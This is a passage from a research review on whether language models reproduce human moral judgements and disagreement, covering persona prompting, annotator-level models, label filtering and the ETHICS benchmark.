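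In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much of people's disagreement about real dilemmas is missing from models' answers. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, with about 32 commenters' verdicts on each. To make it less likely that the models had memorised the text, they rewrote the posts and kept only those that GPT-4o-mini no longer identified as coming from the forum. They then asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, and compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from the commenters.

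OpenAI's models did best among single models, with an average gap of 25 percentage points between the two shares. A panel that combined several companies' models reduced the gap to 22 points. The models came close to people when nearly all commenters agreed. When commenters split about evenly, the gap for OpenAI's models was 34 points, and they often repeated the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

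A gap of 25 points is large. Russo and colleagues report that the dilemmas they collected were spread almost evenly from those that split commenters down the middle to those that united them. If this also holds for the 1,618 they kept, a program that always forecast a 50–50 split, without reading the dilemma, would also be off by about 25 points on average. It would be nearly perfect on the contested dilemmas and very inaccurate on the clear ones, whereas the language models are more accurate on the clear ones than on the contested ones. The program would be more accurate than the models on the contested half, which matters to a researcher who wants to know which questions divide people.

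The models' explanations were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent for the models and 5.5 percent for people. Some of this may be a difference in style, because a model tends to name a value where a commenter might just write "it's her money."

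Russo and colleagues improved the match by 64 percent by telling the models which values people tend to mention on each topic. They took these values from the commenters' own explanations, so the method depends on already having explanations from the people the model is supposed to represent.

### Asking in other languages

One way to look for other cultures' judgements in a language model is to question it in their languages. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated 460 dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine into 107 languages and put them to 19 models, with the two options in both orders. They compared the results with the Moral Machine preferences of people in 130 countries, using figures on where each language's speakers live to link languages to countries. Very few models came close to people's preferences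 overall. The match varied between languages but was not clearly worse for languages with little text online.

Some of the mismatch may come from how the study measured preferences. It set the models to give the same answer every time, and measured a preference as the share of dilemmas in which one side won. A model that always saved the younger person would score 100 percent, while Moral Machine users spared the young about 75 percent of the time. The model would be about 25 points off even though it gave the majority's answer in every dilemma. This gap would show that the model doesn't capture the variation in people's answers, but it wouldn't be evidence that its priorities differ from theirs. Like the original website, the prompts also made the models choose whom to save, which left out the option of treating both sides equally.

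A model's verdict can depend on both the language of the dilemma and the language in which the model writes out its reasoning. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two effects in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* by having models reason in Chinese about English dilemmas and in English about Chinese ones. They used 847 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Across nine models, changing the reasoning language moved the share of verdicts against the narrator by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 for changing the dilemma's language. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

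The experiment includes no verdicts from Chinese people on the Reddit dilemmas or from Americans on the Chinese ones, so it can't show whether the model had switched to a Chinese moral outlook. Li and colleagues also found that the considerations that mattered most to a model stayed much the same in both languages, while its overall severity changed. Most models were more lenient when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese. Their Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, so they may have been lenient partly because they considered less. A researcher who used such a model to stand in for people in China would get results that depend on a setting unrelated to what people in China think.

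Nearly all 13 models in the study were also more lenient than the human baselines. On the Reddit dilemmas, the models found against the narrator 39.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 53.6 percent for the forum. That comparison is only with one online community, whose members choose whether to comment. The Chinese baseline of 50 percent is weaker still, because Li and colleagues derived it from the "right" answers in the original collection, not from a survey of Chinese opinion.

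### Telling a model whom to imitate

Researchers often try to get round the single-participant problem with persona prompting, telling a model to answer as a member of a group, such as a woman over 60 from Egypt. If this worked, one model could supply a varied sample of any population. Russo and colleagues tried it by giving their models an age and gender for each answer, based on what commenters had disclosed. In a second version, they added political leanings, inferred from the other forums the commenters used. The models with personas did slightly worse than OpenAI's models without them.

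Age and gender are weak predictors of a person's moral views, so more detailed personas might improve predictions. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* describes a test of this in six languages. Three models with at most 8 billion parameters were given one of four kinds of information about a real annotator: answers to a moral values questionnaire, answers to a cultural values questionnaire, a self-description, or an earlier choice. They then predicted which of two actions the annotator had chosen in a dilemma. Averaged over models and languages, even the most useful kind of information did not raise predictions significantly above chance. The best individual results, all in English or Spanish, were about 66 on a score where guessing gets about 50. Larger models may use such information better.

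Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, used personas in a more open-ended task. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Then 588 people from matching countries each read one summary and wrote its moral. The models had to answer as a native speaker from the same country. Morals from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer in meaning to a typical person's than two people's morals were to each other, which suggests the models stay near the human average. But the models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

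This is good evidence that personas flatten the differences between people, though most of the lost variation may not be cultural. Two people who shared a language wrote morals only slightly more alike than two who did not (0.43 against 0.42 on Wu and Piper's measure of similarity). Nearly all the variation was therefore between individuals, and a single model playing 14 nationalities is still a single respondent. A fairer test of cultural flattening would check whether the morals a model writes differ more between languages than between repeated runs in one language.

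Wu and Piper also asked readers in each language group to choose between morals, and the readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's to those written by people, including people from their own country. Readers' approval is therefore poor evidence that a model describes them accurately. Raters' approval may also help explain the flattening, since developers use it in training, and an answer that nearly everybody likes will get more of it than one that reflects a minority's view.

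Personas can also caricature groups by exaggerating the differences between them. Returning only the most common answer can cause this as well as flattening. Suppose 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another accept some act, and a model playing each nationality always gives that country's majority answer. The model will show complete agreement within each country and complete disagreement between them, although the true difference is 20 percentage points.

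In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro play people from ten national backgrounds and judge whether 500 question-and-answer pairs about public issues expressed appropriate values. Some pairs of personas, including the Arabic and German ones, agreed on fewer than 70 percent of the items. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of real conflict between value systems. It may be, but they had no human judgements of the same items, so they couldn't tell how much of the disagreement exists among people and how much came from the model.

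### Replacing participants

Despite the correlation, Dillion and colleagues think models will probably never fully replace human participants, but could help researchers try out half-formed ideas, test questionnaire items before a study and look for supporting evidence afterwards. In their view, such results should change a researcher's beliefs only slightly. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) quotes another group of researchers who similarly argue that simulated participants could at least suggest hypotheses for others to confirm with people.

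Using a model to choose between hypotheses is easy to defend, because the chosen hypothesis is still tested on people. But the model's blind spots can lead a researcher to drop a good idea. Someone who used the models in Sauter and Schirmer's study this way might well have dropped the hypothesis about family, although family had the largest effect on people. Trying out questionnaire items on a model has a similar weakness. A pilot is partly meant to catch wording errors, and a pilot with GPT-4o-mini would not have revealed that somebody had typed "shave" for "shame".

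*AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, a reply by Long, Laskowski and other colleagues (2024), argues that human subjects are "in various ways indispensable". According to Schröder and colleagues' summary of one of the arguments, even if a model nearly always matched people, a researcher could not be sure that it would do so in the next study. The researcher would have to check with human data, and so might as well have used people from the start.

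The argument is too strong if a small check can support a large simulation. A researcher with 1,000 scenarios could ask people about 100 chosen at random. If the model predicted their answers well, including how far people disagreed, the researcher could reasonably rely on it for the other 900. But the check covers only scenarios of the same kind and people from the same population. In Schröder and colleagues' experiment, changing a few words spoiled a nearly perfect match. They recommend validating a model against human answers for every new use.

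Researchers have seldom designed their tests to find out whether language models can describe people's moral judgements. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on carefully curated scenarios. They are concerned with whether models are fit to give moral advice, and matching people may be the wrong goal for that. Models used to describe people should match them, but agreement on scenarios chosen for being clear is weak evidence of agreement on unclear ones.

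Researchers also need to test a model separately for each population. A model that predicts Americans' judgements well could still fail with Indonesians, and success with Americans doesn't show that the model will work when prompted to answer as an Indonesian. Stand-ins would be especially useful for people who are hard to reach, but these people have often written little of the text that models learn from, and few studies have recorded their judgements. Before using a model in place of Hadza participants, researchers would need to collect enough judgements from the Hadza to test it, which is much of the work they had hoped to avoid.

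## Models that keep each annotator's judgement separate

Language models tend to give one answer to questions that people answer differently. Models trained on crowd labels often do the same because their developers kept only one label per item and discarded the other votes. Some researchers have instead kept every annotator's judgement and trained models to predict how people disagree.

### What a majority label leaves out

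Suppose 60 percent of a population judges an act wrong, and a developer asks three people picked at random. The chance that all three say "wrong" is 0.6³, or 21.6 percent, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 percent. The majority label is therefore "wrong" 64.8 percent of the time and "acceptable" the other 35.2 percent. The three people disagree 72 percent of the time, but the stored label doesn't show whether they did.

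Asking more people doesn't capture their disagreement if the developer keeps only the majority label. If 60 percent of people think an action is wrong, the label will be "wrong" 68 percent of the time with five annotators and about 98 percent of the time with 101. Adding annotators makes the label more likely to match the majority view, but a worse guide to how many people hold that view.

Majority labels from small panels can also make groups look more different than they are. *D3CODE*, the study of 4,309 people in 21 countries, lists comments whose majority labels differed most across its eight regions. One is a question about whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. The majority label was "offensive" in four regions, including North America, and "not offensive" in the other four, including Western Europe. As few as three people in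 a region rated each comment. Even if exactly half the people in every region found a comment offensive, the eight majority labels would split four to four by chance 27 percent of the time. The regions may differ about this comment, but their majority labels are poor evidence that they do.

### Scoring a model on the split

If 60 percent of people judge an act wrong, one model might predict "wrong" with certainty and another might predict it with 60 percent probability. Both give "wrong" as their most likely answer, so their held-out accuracy on that act is the same. To distinguish them, a researcher has to measure how far each prediction is from the actual split.

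*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict disagreement among annotators. For labels with no natural order, the competition scored predictions by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of annotators choosing each option. If annotators split 60/40 between two options, an overconfident model that predicts 100/0 gets |1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4| = 0.8, and a model that predicts 60/40 gets 0.

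For ratings on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies any misplaced probability by the number of steps it has to move. Suppose everyone rates an act "bad", the second of five points. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for a model that predicts "very bad" and 3 for a model that predicts "very good". The Manhattan distance is 2 for both.

Earlier rounds of the competition used cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the answers people chose. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped it because an earlier study had found that it can give counterintuitive scores. For example, a perfect forecast of a 60–40 split gets 0.67, while a forecast of 80 percent for an answer that everybody gives gets 0.22, which looks better.

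No measure can make up for having too few judgements per item. With three annotators, the observed share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so even a correct forecast of a 60–40 split would miss the observed share by 23 percentage points on average. With about 32 verdicts per dilemma, as Russo and colleagues had, it would miss by about seven.

### Distributions, individuals and groups

A developer can train a model to predict directly what share of annotators chose each option, instead of the majority label. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* that this requires many people to judge the same items. The model also doesn't show who disagrees or why.

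Another approach is to train on one judgement at a time, together with the identity of the person who made it. In a common design, every text passes through shared layers, which then feed a separate output for each annotator. The developer can average these outputs to get a distribution. Annotators don't have to judge the same items, but each must judge a lot of them. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tried this design on two datasets with more than 2,000 annotators each. Many annotators had supplied only about 20 labels for training, and the results were poor. Social Chemistry 101 has about 2,700 sets of labels per worker, so it would suit the design better in that respect, but the model would mostly learn how each worker interprets other people's rules.

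A model can also be given a description of the annotator, such as age and gender, instead of being told which individual is judging. It can then make predictions for people who have labelled nothing, but it gives everyone with the same description the same prediction. It cannot represent disagreement among people who share a description unless it predicts a distribution of judgements for each group.

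### The Annotator Layer

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) modelled individual annotators of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, a collection of 35,108 tweets on seven topics. Twenty-three trained annotators marked the moral concerns expressed in the tweets, with three or four annotators for most tweets. For each of five concerns, an annotator could mark a virtue (such as care), the opposite vice (harm) or neither. An annotator's labels record which concerns they saw in a tweet, not whether they thought an act was wrong, so the labels would fail the elicitation test. They can still show whether a model can learn how people's readings of moral language differ.

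The model starts from BERT, an older Google language model, which turns a tweet into 768 numbers. Another layer reduces these to three scores, for virtue, vice and neither. The Annotator Layer then adjusts the result for each annotator. In the simpler version, each annotator has three numbers, which the model adds to the scores before converting them into probabilities. Suppose a tweet scores 0 for care (the virtue), 1 for harm (the vice) and 1 for neither. The probability of "harm" is 42 percent for an annotator whose three numbers are all 0, and 67 percent for one whose number for harm is 1 and whose other two are 0.

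This version can represent an annotator who sees harm more readily in every tweet, but not one who sees it mainly in tweets about the police. The larger version can represent both because it gives each annotator their own 771 weights for turning 256 features of the tweet into the three scores.

Ren and colleagues compared both versions of the Annotator Layer with a BERT model that wasn't given the annotator's identity. The table gives BERT's F1 score for predicting individual labels and how many points each version added. F1 runs from 0 to 100, and both missed labels and false alarms lower it. Here, rare labels count as much as common ones.

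| Concern | BERT alone | Gain with three numbers per annotator | Gain with 771 weights per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | +4.2 | +10.2 |

Some improvement was to be expected, because BERT alone has to make the same prediction for two annotators who disagree. The gain from the simpler version may also have little to do with morality, since it did about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced its learned numbers with a measure of how often each annotator used each label. An annotator might use "harm" often because they feel strongly about harm, or because they are looser about which tweets they think express it.

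The larger version must have learned more than that, but its results are hard to interpret too. The annotators worked in clusters, some of which had no tweets in common, so people in different clusters may seem to differ only because they read different tweets. To avoid this problem, Ren and colleagues compared four annotators from one cluster. Two of them leaned towards marking harm and away from marking care, but had opposite tendencies on fairness. If these patterns reflect the annotators' outlooks, a single strictness score for each person would not capture them.

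The model did worse at producing one answer per tweet. Ren and colleagues averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators, took the most probable label and compared it with the majority label. The simpler version was about as accurate as a BERT model trained on majority labels, but the larger version was much less accurate. Ren and colleagues attribute this to having to predict how annotators would label kinds of tweet those annotators had never seen. Another possible reason is that the majority label comes from the three or four people who labelled the tweet, while the average covers all 23 annotators, so the two could differ even if every individual prediction were right. Averaging the predictions for only those three or four people would show how much this matters.

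Combining individual predictions has worked better on tasks other than moral judgement. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a large language model examples of each annotator's past labels and asked it to predict new ones. When they pooled these predictions into distributions, the results were competitive with those of other teams in the competition, whose tasks included detecting irony and sarcasm.

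Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs the identity of the person answering as input, which most applications can't provide. They also had no demographic data or moral questionnaire answers for the annotators, so they couldn't check whether the differences the model learned matched anything else about these people.

### Does it help to know someone's group?

Two groups can differ a lot even when knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and 70 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men judge an act wrong. Guessing "wrong" for everybody is correct 60 percent of the time. Knowing each person's gender doesn't improve on that, because "wrong" is still the best guess for women and either guess is correct for half of the men. A description of women's and men's views should still report the 20-point difference.

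Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether demographics help to predict individuals' ratings. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 Americans judged, for example, how polite or offensive a text was. When the model had trained on other ratings by the same people, knowing their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but knowing which person gave the rating improved them much more. For people it had not trained on, the demographic details made almost no difference. The improvement from demographics was concentrated among people with a unique combination of details, which the model had apparently used to identify them.

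Zhang and Çöltekin came to the opposite conclusion using fuller descriptions of the annotators, which included political ideology and sexuality. On a hate-speech dataset, their best demographic model had an F1 of 0.725 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.415 for a model that used only the text. But nearly all of the 2,316 annotators appeared in both the training and the test data, so the model could easily have used these detailed profiles to recognise individual annotators too. The size of the gain also depended on which program encoded the texts. With two other encoders, the text-only model scored about 0.70 and the demographic model about 0.71. On a second dataset, of toxic comments, the demographic model scored 0.03 or 0.04 higher with those encoders.

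Sorensen and colleagues tested their models only on people who had supplied no training data. Demographics substantially helped predict answers in a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was a strong predictor, but added little elsewhere. A few of a person's own earlier answers helped much more. A language model could condense those answers into a short description of the person's values, which kept more than 70 percent of the useful information. Their one dataset of moral judgements had no demographics, so it is unclear how much demographics would help predict those judgements.

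One reason demographics predict so little may be that people in the same group have different moral outlooks. *D3CODE* used a clustering program to sort participants into six groups by their responses to 36 statements about six moral concerns. Regions were spread unevenly across these clusters. The cluster that agreed most with all six kinds of statement came mostly from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. The smallest cluster agreed least and came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania, and China and its neighbours. Region is therefore a rough guide to a person's answers, though part of the pattern may come from how readily people agree with survey statements of any kind.

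However, people with similar moral values did not necessarily judge comments alike. Members agreed significantly more with one another than with outsiders in six of the eight regions, but in only one of the six moral clusters. In another cluster, they agreed less with one another than with outsiders. Agreement was low even within regions, at no more than 0.14 on a scale like alpha's. So neither a person's region nor their answers to a moral questionnaire is a good guide to which comments they will find offensive.

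### Carelessness or dissent?

Some disagreement is surely error, because annotators misread texts and click the wrong button. A model that learns these errors will reproduce them as if they were moral differences. In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) tested two filters meant to remove unreliable labels before training. Their three datasets included the Twitter corpus that Ren and colleagues later used.

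One filter removes the texts that annotators disagree about most. It uses entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of annotators who chose each label. Entropy is 0 when all annotators choose the same label and highest when each chooses a different one.

The other filter removes single labels that look out of place. It represents the texts as points, with similar texts close together, and gives each label a silhouette score:

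*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the average distance from the text to other texts with the same label, and *b* is the average distance to texts with the nearest alternative label. If an annotator labels a tweet "purity" when most similar tweets are labelled "harm", *a* might be 0.8 and *b* 0.5. The score would then be −0.375, making the label a candidate for removal.

Removing the labels with the lowest silhouette scores made models more accurate on all three datasets, while removing the texts with the highest entropy clearly helped only on the Twitter corpus. Removing the same amount of data at random brought no improvement, so the gain didn't come from having less data. But Mokhberian and colleagues filtered the data before setting aside the test items, which also removed difficult cases from the test, so the gain could have come partly from an easier test.

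Both filters can remove dissent as if it were error. Mokhberian and colleagues give the example of a tweet that welcomes the arrest of six police officers over the treatment of Freddie Gray, and note that its labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police. The entropy filter would remove such a tweet early because annotators disagree about it. The researchers warn that filtering could remove the labels of particular groups, and suggest taking care to keep the data balanced.

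The Annotator Layer's results on the same corpus show that not all the disagreement is random, since knowing who is answering can't help predict random slips. But predictable labels can still be wrong. For example, someone who misunderstood what "purity" meant in the instructions would make the same mistake on every tweet.

Asking the same annotators again is one way to find slips. Suppose 10 percent of annotators call an act "acceptable". If they all think it is wrong and slipped at random, about nine in ten of them will say "wrong" next time. If they really think it is acceptable, most will say so again.

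In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They repeated six of the cases twice in each session, over three to five sessions, and reordered the details so that participants would be less likely to remember the cases. On average, the 404 participants changed their answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. Of the 1,410 people who started, only these 404 passed every attention check and came back at least twice, so ordinary crowd workers may be less consistent.

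Participants may change their answers for reasons other than carelessness. They were less consistent on cases with more conflicting considerations, and also when they took longer to answer. If they had been rushing, we would expect their quick answers to be the less consistent ones. Some may have changed their minds after thinking more about the question.

Annotators can also review their own reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four annotators judge whether one sentence followed from another and explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without being told whose they were. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation. Annotators upheld 89 percent of their explanations, but 188 of the 500 items had at least one error. Removing the rejected labels raised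 alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so a good deal of disagreement remained.

The results of this method would be harder to interpret for moral questions, because a judgement that someone abandons after reading other people's reasons may have been a slip or a sincere view they no longer hold. A researcher interested in considered judgements, as Rawls was, would use the later answer, while one who wants to know how people ordinarily judge might keep the earlier one. The method is also slow, at about 41 hours per annotator for 500 items. Researchers could still apply it to a sample of a large dataset to estimate how much of the disagreement is error, without deleting anyone's labels.

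### Describing a group and deciding for it

A researcher can simply report that 60 percent of a group thinks an act is wrong, but a system that has to act needs a single answer. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing any method for getting one from people's differing views is itself a moral choice. The system's designers must decide whose views count, how much weight each gets and which procedure combines them. Their main example is an automated moderator that has to remove or keep a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. Even if the designers know what share of people would remove the photograph, they still have to choose a rule for turning those opinions into a decision.

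Choosing a rule for combining annotators' judgements is hard, partly because reasonable requirements can conflict. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority has no consistent ranking. Baum and Slavkovik cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no way of combining preferences can meet all of a short list of attractive conditions. A description of the three people avoids this problem because it can list their rankings separately.

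Baum and Slavkovik also discuss Amartya Sen's idea that some decisions belong to individuals. If a phone's owner thinks nudity is wrong and wants the phone to block it, it doesn't matter what most other people accept. A model of that owner's judgements would be more useful here than an accurate model of the whole population.

A majority vote is a rule for making decisions. It may be a sensible one for a moderator, but a dataset meant to describe people doesn't need a single answer for each item. Researchers still have to choose whom to include, but that depends on which people the claim is about, not on whether those people's views should decide anything.

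### People who were never asked

The model that Ren and colleagues built has weights for only 23 people. Sorensen and colleagues' method can extend to new people, but only after they have answered some questions. For an unsurveyed group, a developer could fall back on demographics, which have predicted little about unfamiliar individuals, or borrow the weights of annotators who seem similar. Borrowing assumes that the group judges as those annotators do, which only the group's own answers could confirm. Reweighting can't supply those answers either. A model that kept every label in Social Chemistry 101 separate could preserve all the recorded disagreement among the dataset's 137 workers, but it would have no judgements from anyone living in Indonesia or Nigeria.

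## ETHICS, where models and people agree for different reasons

ETHICS is a well-known test of whether language models can predict moral judgements. Its makers removed most of the items on which their annotators disagreed. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built it from more than 130,000 items, most of which Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote and labelled (*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, 2020). Some of the items later went into Delphi's Norm Bank. Other researchers have since used ETHICS to test whether models that give the same answers as people also give the same reasons.

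### The five parts

| Part | What the annotator or model decides |
|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether an act is morally wrong |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable |
| Justice | Whether it is reasonable to expect or treat someone in a certain way |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two similar situations contains more well-being |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a person shows a certain character trait |

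Three parts of ETHICS are named after normative theories, but workers can answer the questions without accepting those theories. A worker can say that a day at the beach contains more well-being than a day in traffic without thinking it morally better. The utilitarianism labels therefore largely fail the elicitation test, as do labels for character traits that have little to do with morality. The commonsense questions ask for moral judgements most directly.

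### What the filter removed

For most of the short items, Hendrycks and colleagues required at least four of five workers to agree. They required all three workers to agree on virtue items and a majority of seven workers on utilitarianism items. The commonsense part also includes longer Reddit posts, which they kept only if 95 percent of the votes went the same way. Requiring agreement makes sense for a test that marks each answer right or wrong, because each item needs an agreed answer.

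The filter lets through some divisive items, with labels that look as secure as the rest. If 60 percent of workers would call an act wrong, five workers picked at random will still agree by at least four to one 42 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent of the time if 95 percent would call it wrong.

A test made of items people agree on can't show whether a model captures disagreement, even if it compares the predicted split in opinion with the actual one. A model that always predicts unanimity would be only 5 points off on an act that splits people 95–5. It would be 40 points off on a 60–40 split, but the filter removes most such acts.

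Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 contentious items and tested whether models could recognise them. The score was how often a model was more uncertain about a randomly chosen contentious item than about a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and their models scored 56 to 69 percent. The models date from around 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a model can predict agreed labels and still be poor at recognising contentious items. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against using the dataset for questions on which people disagree.

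ETHICS includes one comparison outside the English-speaking West. Ten Mechanical Turk workers in India judged each of the short commonsense items, and their answers matched the American labels 93.9 percent of the time. The filter used no answers from India, so it could not have produced this agreement. When American workers agree about an everyday act, then, Indian workers who read English and use the same website usually agree with them. The comparison did not cover acts that divide Americans, or acts that matter in India but that no North American or British worker thought to describe.

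*JETHICS* (2025) introduces a Japanese dataset with the same five parts as ETHICS and items written by Japanese workers. Having each dataset's workers judge translated samples from the other would help show how much the 93.9 percent depends on who chose the situations.

### Does an ethics benchmark need moral facts?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark compares a model's answers with correct ones. For answers to be morally correct, there must be moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, a view called moral realism. Many philosophers reject it. Some think moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others think they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a side, but they object that researchers assume realism without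 defending it, and then measure only how well a model agrees with a particular set of people.

Their main example is the Moral Machine, and they say that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. That point doesn't apply to ETHICS, because Hendrycks and colleagues left dilemmas out. The rest of the argument does apply. Hendrycks and colleagues say that ETHICS assesses a model's "knowledge of basic concepts of morality", but agreement among crowd workers isn't enough to establish that their answers are moral knowledge.

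"Aligning AI With Shared Human Values" also says that models trained on ETHICS predict "widespread moral judgments". The objection does not undermine this claim, because the correct answers here are facts about what people judge, which exist whether or not there are moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni allow that researchers could benchmark agreement with social conventions, but add that conventions are relative, so researchers must say whose they mean, which a descriptive study has to do anyway.

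They also argue that benchmarking ethics would be impossible even if there were moral facts, because no dataset can cover every situation. But a good sample of situations would be enough for most purposes, as with the similar objection to Delphi's data. ETHICS isn't such a sample, because its makers chose clear items, and many new situations won't be clear.

### The same labels from new annotators

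Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected judgements and reasons for 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each part. They left out items that a reader could settle from the wording or from practical knowledge alone. Three people from a pool of five, with a broadly Central European background, judged each item. Seven language models judged the same items: three leading commercial models, which newer ones have since replaced, and four smaller open models.

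Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the annotators' majority label on 88.9 percent of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7 percent and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3 percent. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by about three items. The best open model reached 85.9 percent. The commercial models did best on commonsense morality (91 to 94 percent) and less well on justice (82 to 88) and virtue (84 to 86).

The models match the majority of three annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, which was 88.1 percent of the time. But that figure compares pairs of people, so a fairer comparison is with a fourth person from the same pool. If the annotators are interchangeable, that person would match the majority between 88 and 93 percent of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few items or spread evenly over all of them. The models are therefore about as close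 to the majority as another annotator would be, or up to about four points further away.

This is good evidence that the models can predict these annotators' verdicts on fairly clear cases. But ETHICS has been public since 2020, so the models may have been trained on many of the items with their original labels. They can't have memorised the new annotators' reasons, which may partly explain why they match people better on labels than on reasons.

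### Comparing reasons

When annotators judged an act in the commonsense part morally wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles: avoiding harm, truthfulness, keeping promises, justice, making amends, helping others, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respect. The models chose from the same list. Machidon and colleagues adapted it from the philosopher Robert Audi, who had built on W. D. Ross's list of basic duties.

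Machidon and colleagues compared two sets of ticks using Jaccard overlap, the number of principles in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose Ana ticks harm and respect for an item, and Boris ticks harm and truthfulness. They share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. If Boris had ticked only harm, the overlap would have been 0.5, even though his main reason might be the same as Ana's. The measure therefore also depends on how many principles people tend to tick.

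For deontology, annotators and models also classified the excuse as irrelevant, morally right, morally wrong or a sign that the duty was impossible to fulfil. For justice, they chose one kind of reason, such as "deserved". The last two rows of the table below give the share of pairs that chose the same option.

| Reasons compared | People with people | Commercial models with each other | People with models |
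|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, principles | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Deontology, principles | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Deontology, status of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Justice, kind of reason | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The gap between 0.687 and 0.350 mostly shows that the models resemble one another. To judge whether they resemble people, one should compare 0.350 with 0.420, because a model whose reasons were just like another annotator's would score about 0.42, not 1. The shortfall is 0.07 for commonsense principles and 0.03 for deontology principles. The last column appears to include the open models, so the commercial ones could be somewhat closer to people than its figures indicate.

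A model can overlap with people more than they overlap with each other. If 60 percent of annotators tick only harm and 40 percent tick only respect, two randomly chosen annotators will overlap by 0.52 on average, while a model that always ticks harm will overlap with them by 0.6. The models were consistent enough to benefit from this, but their overlap with people still fell short of 0.42.

The differences between models and annotators also have a pattern. In the commonsense part, harm was the most common reason for everyone, but respect made up 25.7 percent of the reasons the commercial models ticked and 18.4 percent of those the annotators ticked. The annotators chose promises and truthfulness more often. In deontology, the annotators' most common verdict on an excuse was "irrelevant" (37.9 percent), while the commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time.

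A model's score on labels also doesn't predict how well its reasons match the annotators'. Claude and Gemini agreed with the majority label almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the annotators' than Claude's.

### The stolen car

In one deontology item, the question is whether someone is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all seven models rejected the excuse. Two annotators called it irrelevant, presumably because a driver owes the toll no matter who owns the car, while all the models called it morally wrong.

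Machidon and colleagues conclude that the models were judging the theft instead of the link between the excuse and the duty. That is plausible, but people and models may differ less than this suggests. The excuse is both irrelevant and an admission of theft, and the form allowed only one answer, so an annotator who noticed both had to decide which was the main point. The third annotator chose something other than "irrelevant". People and models may have noticed the same two facts and interpreted the form differently.

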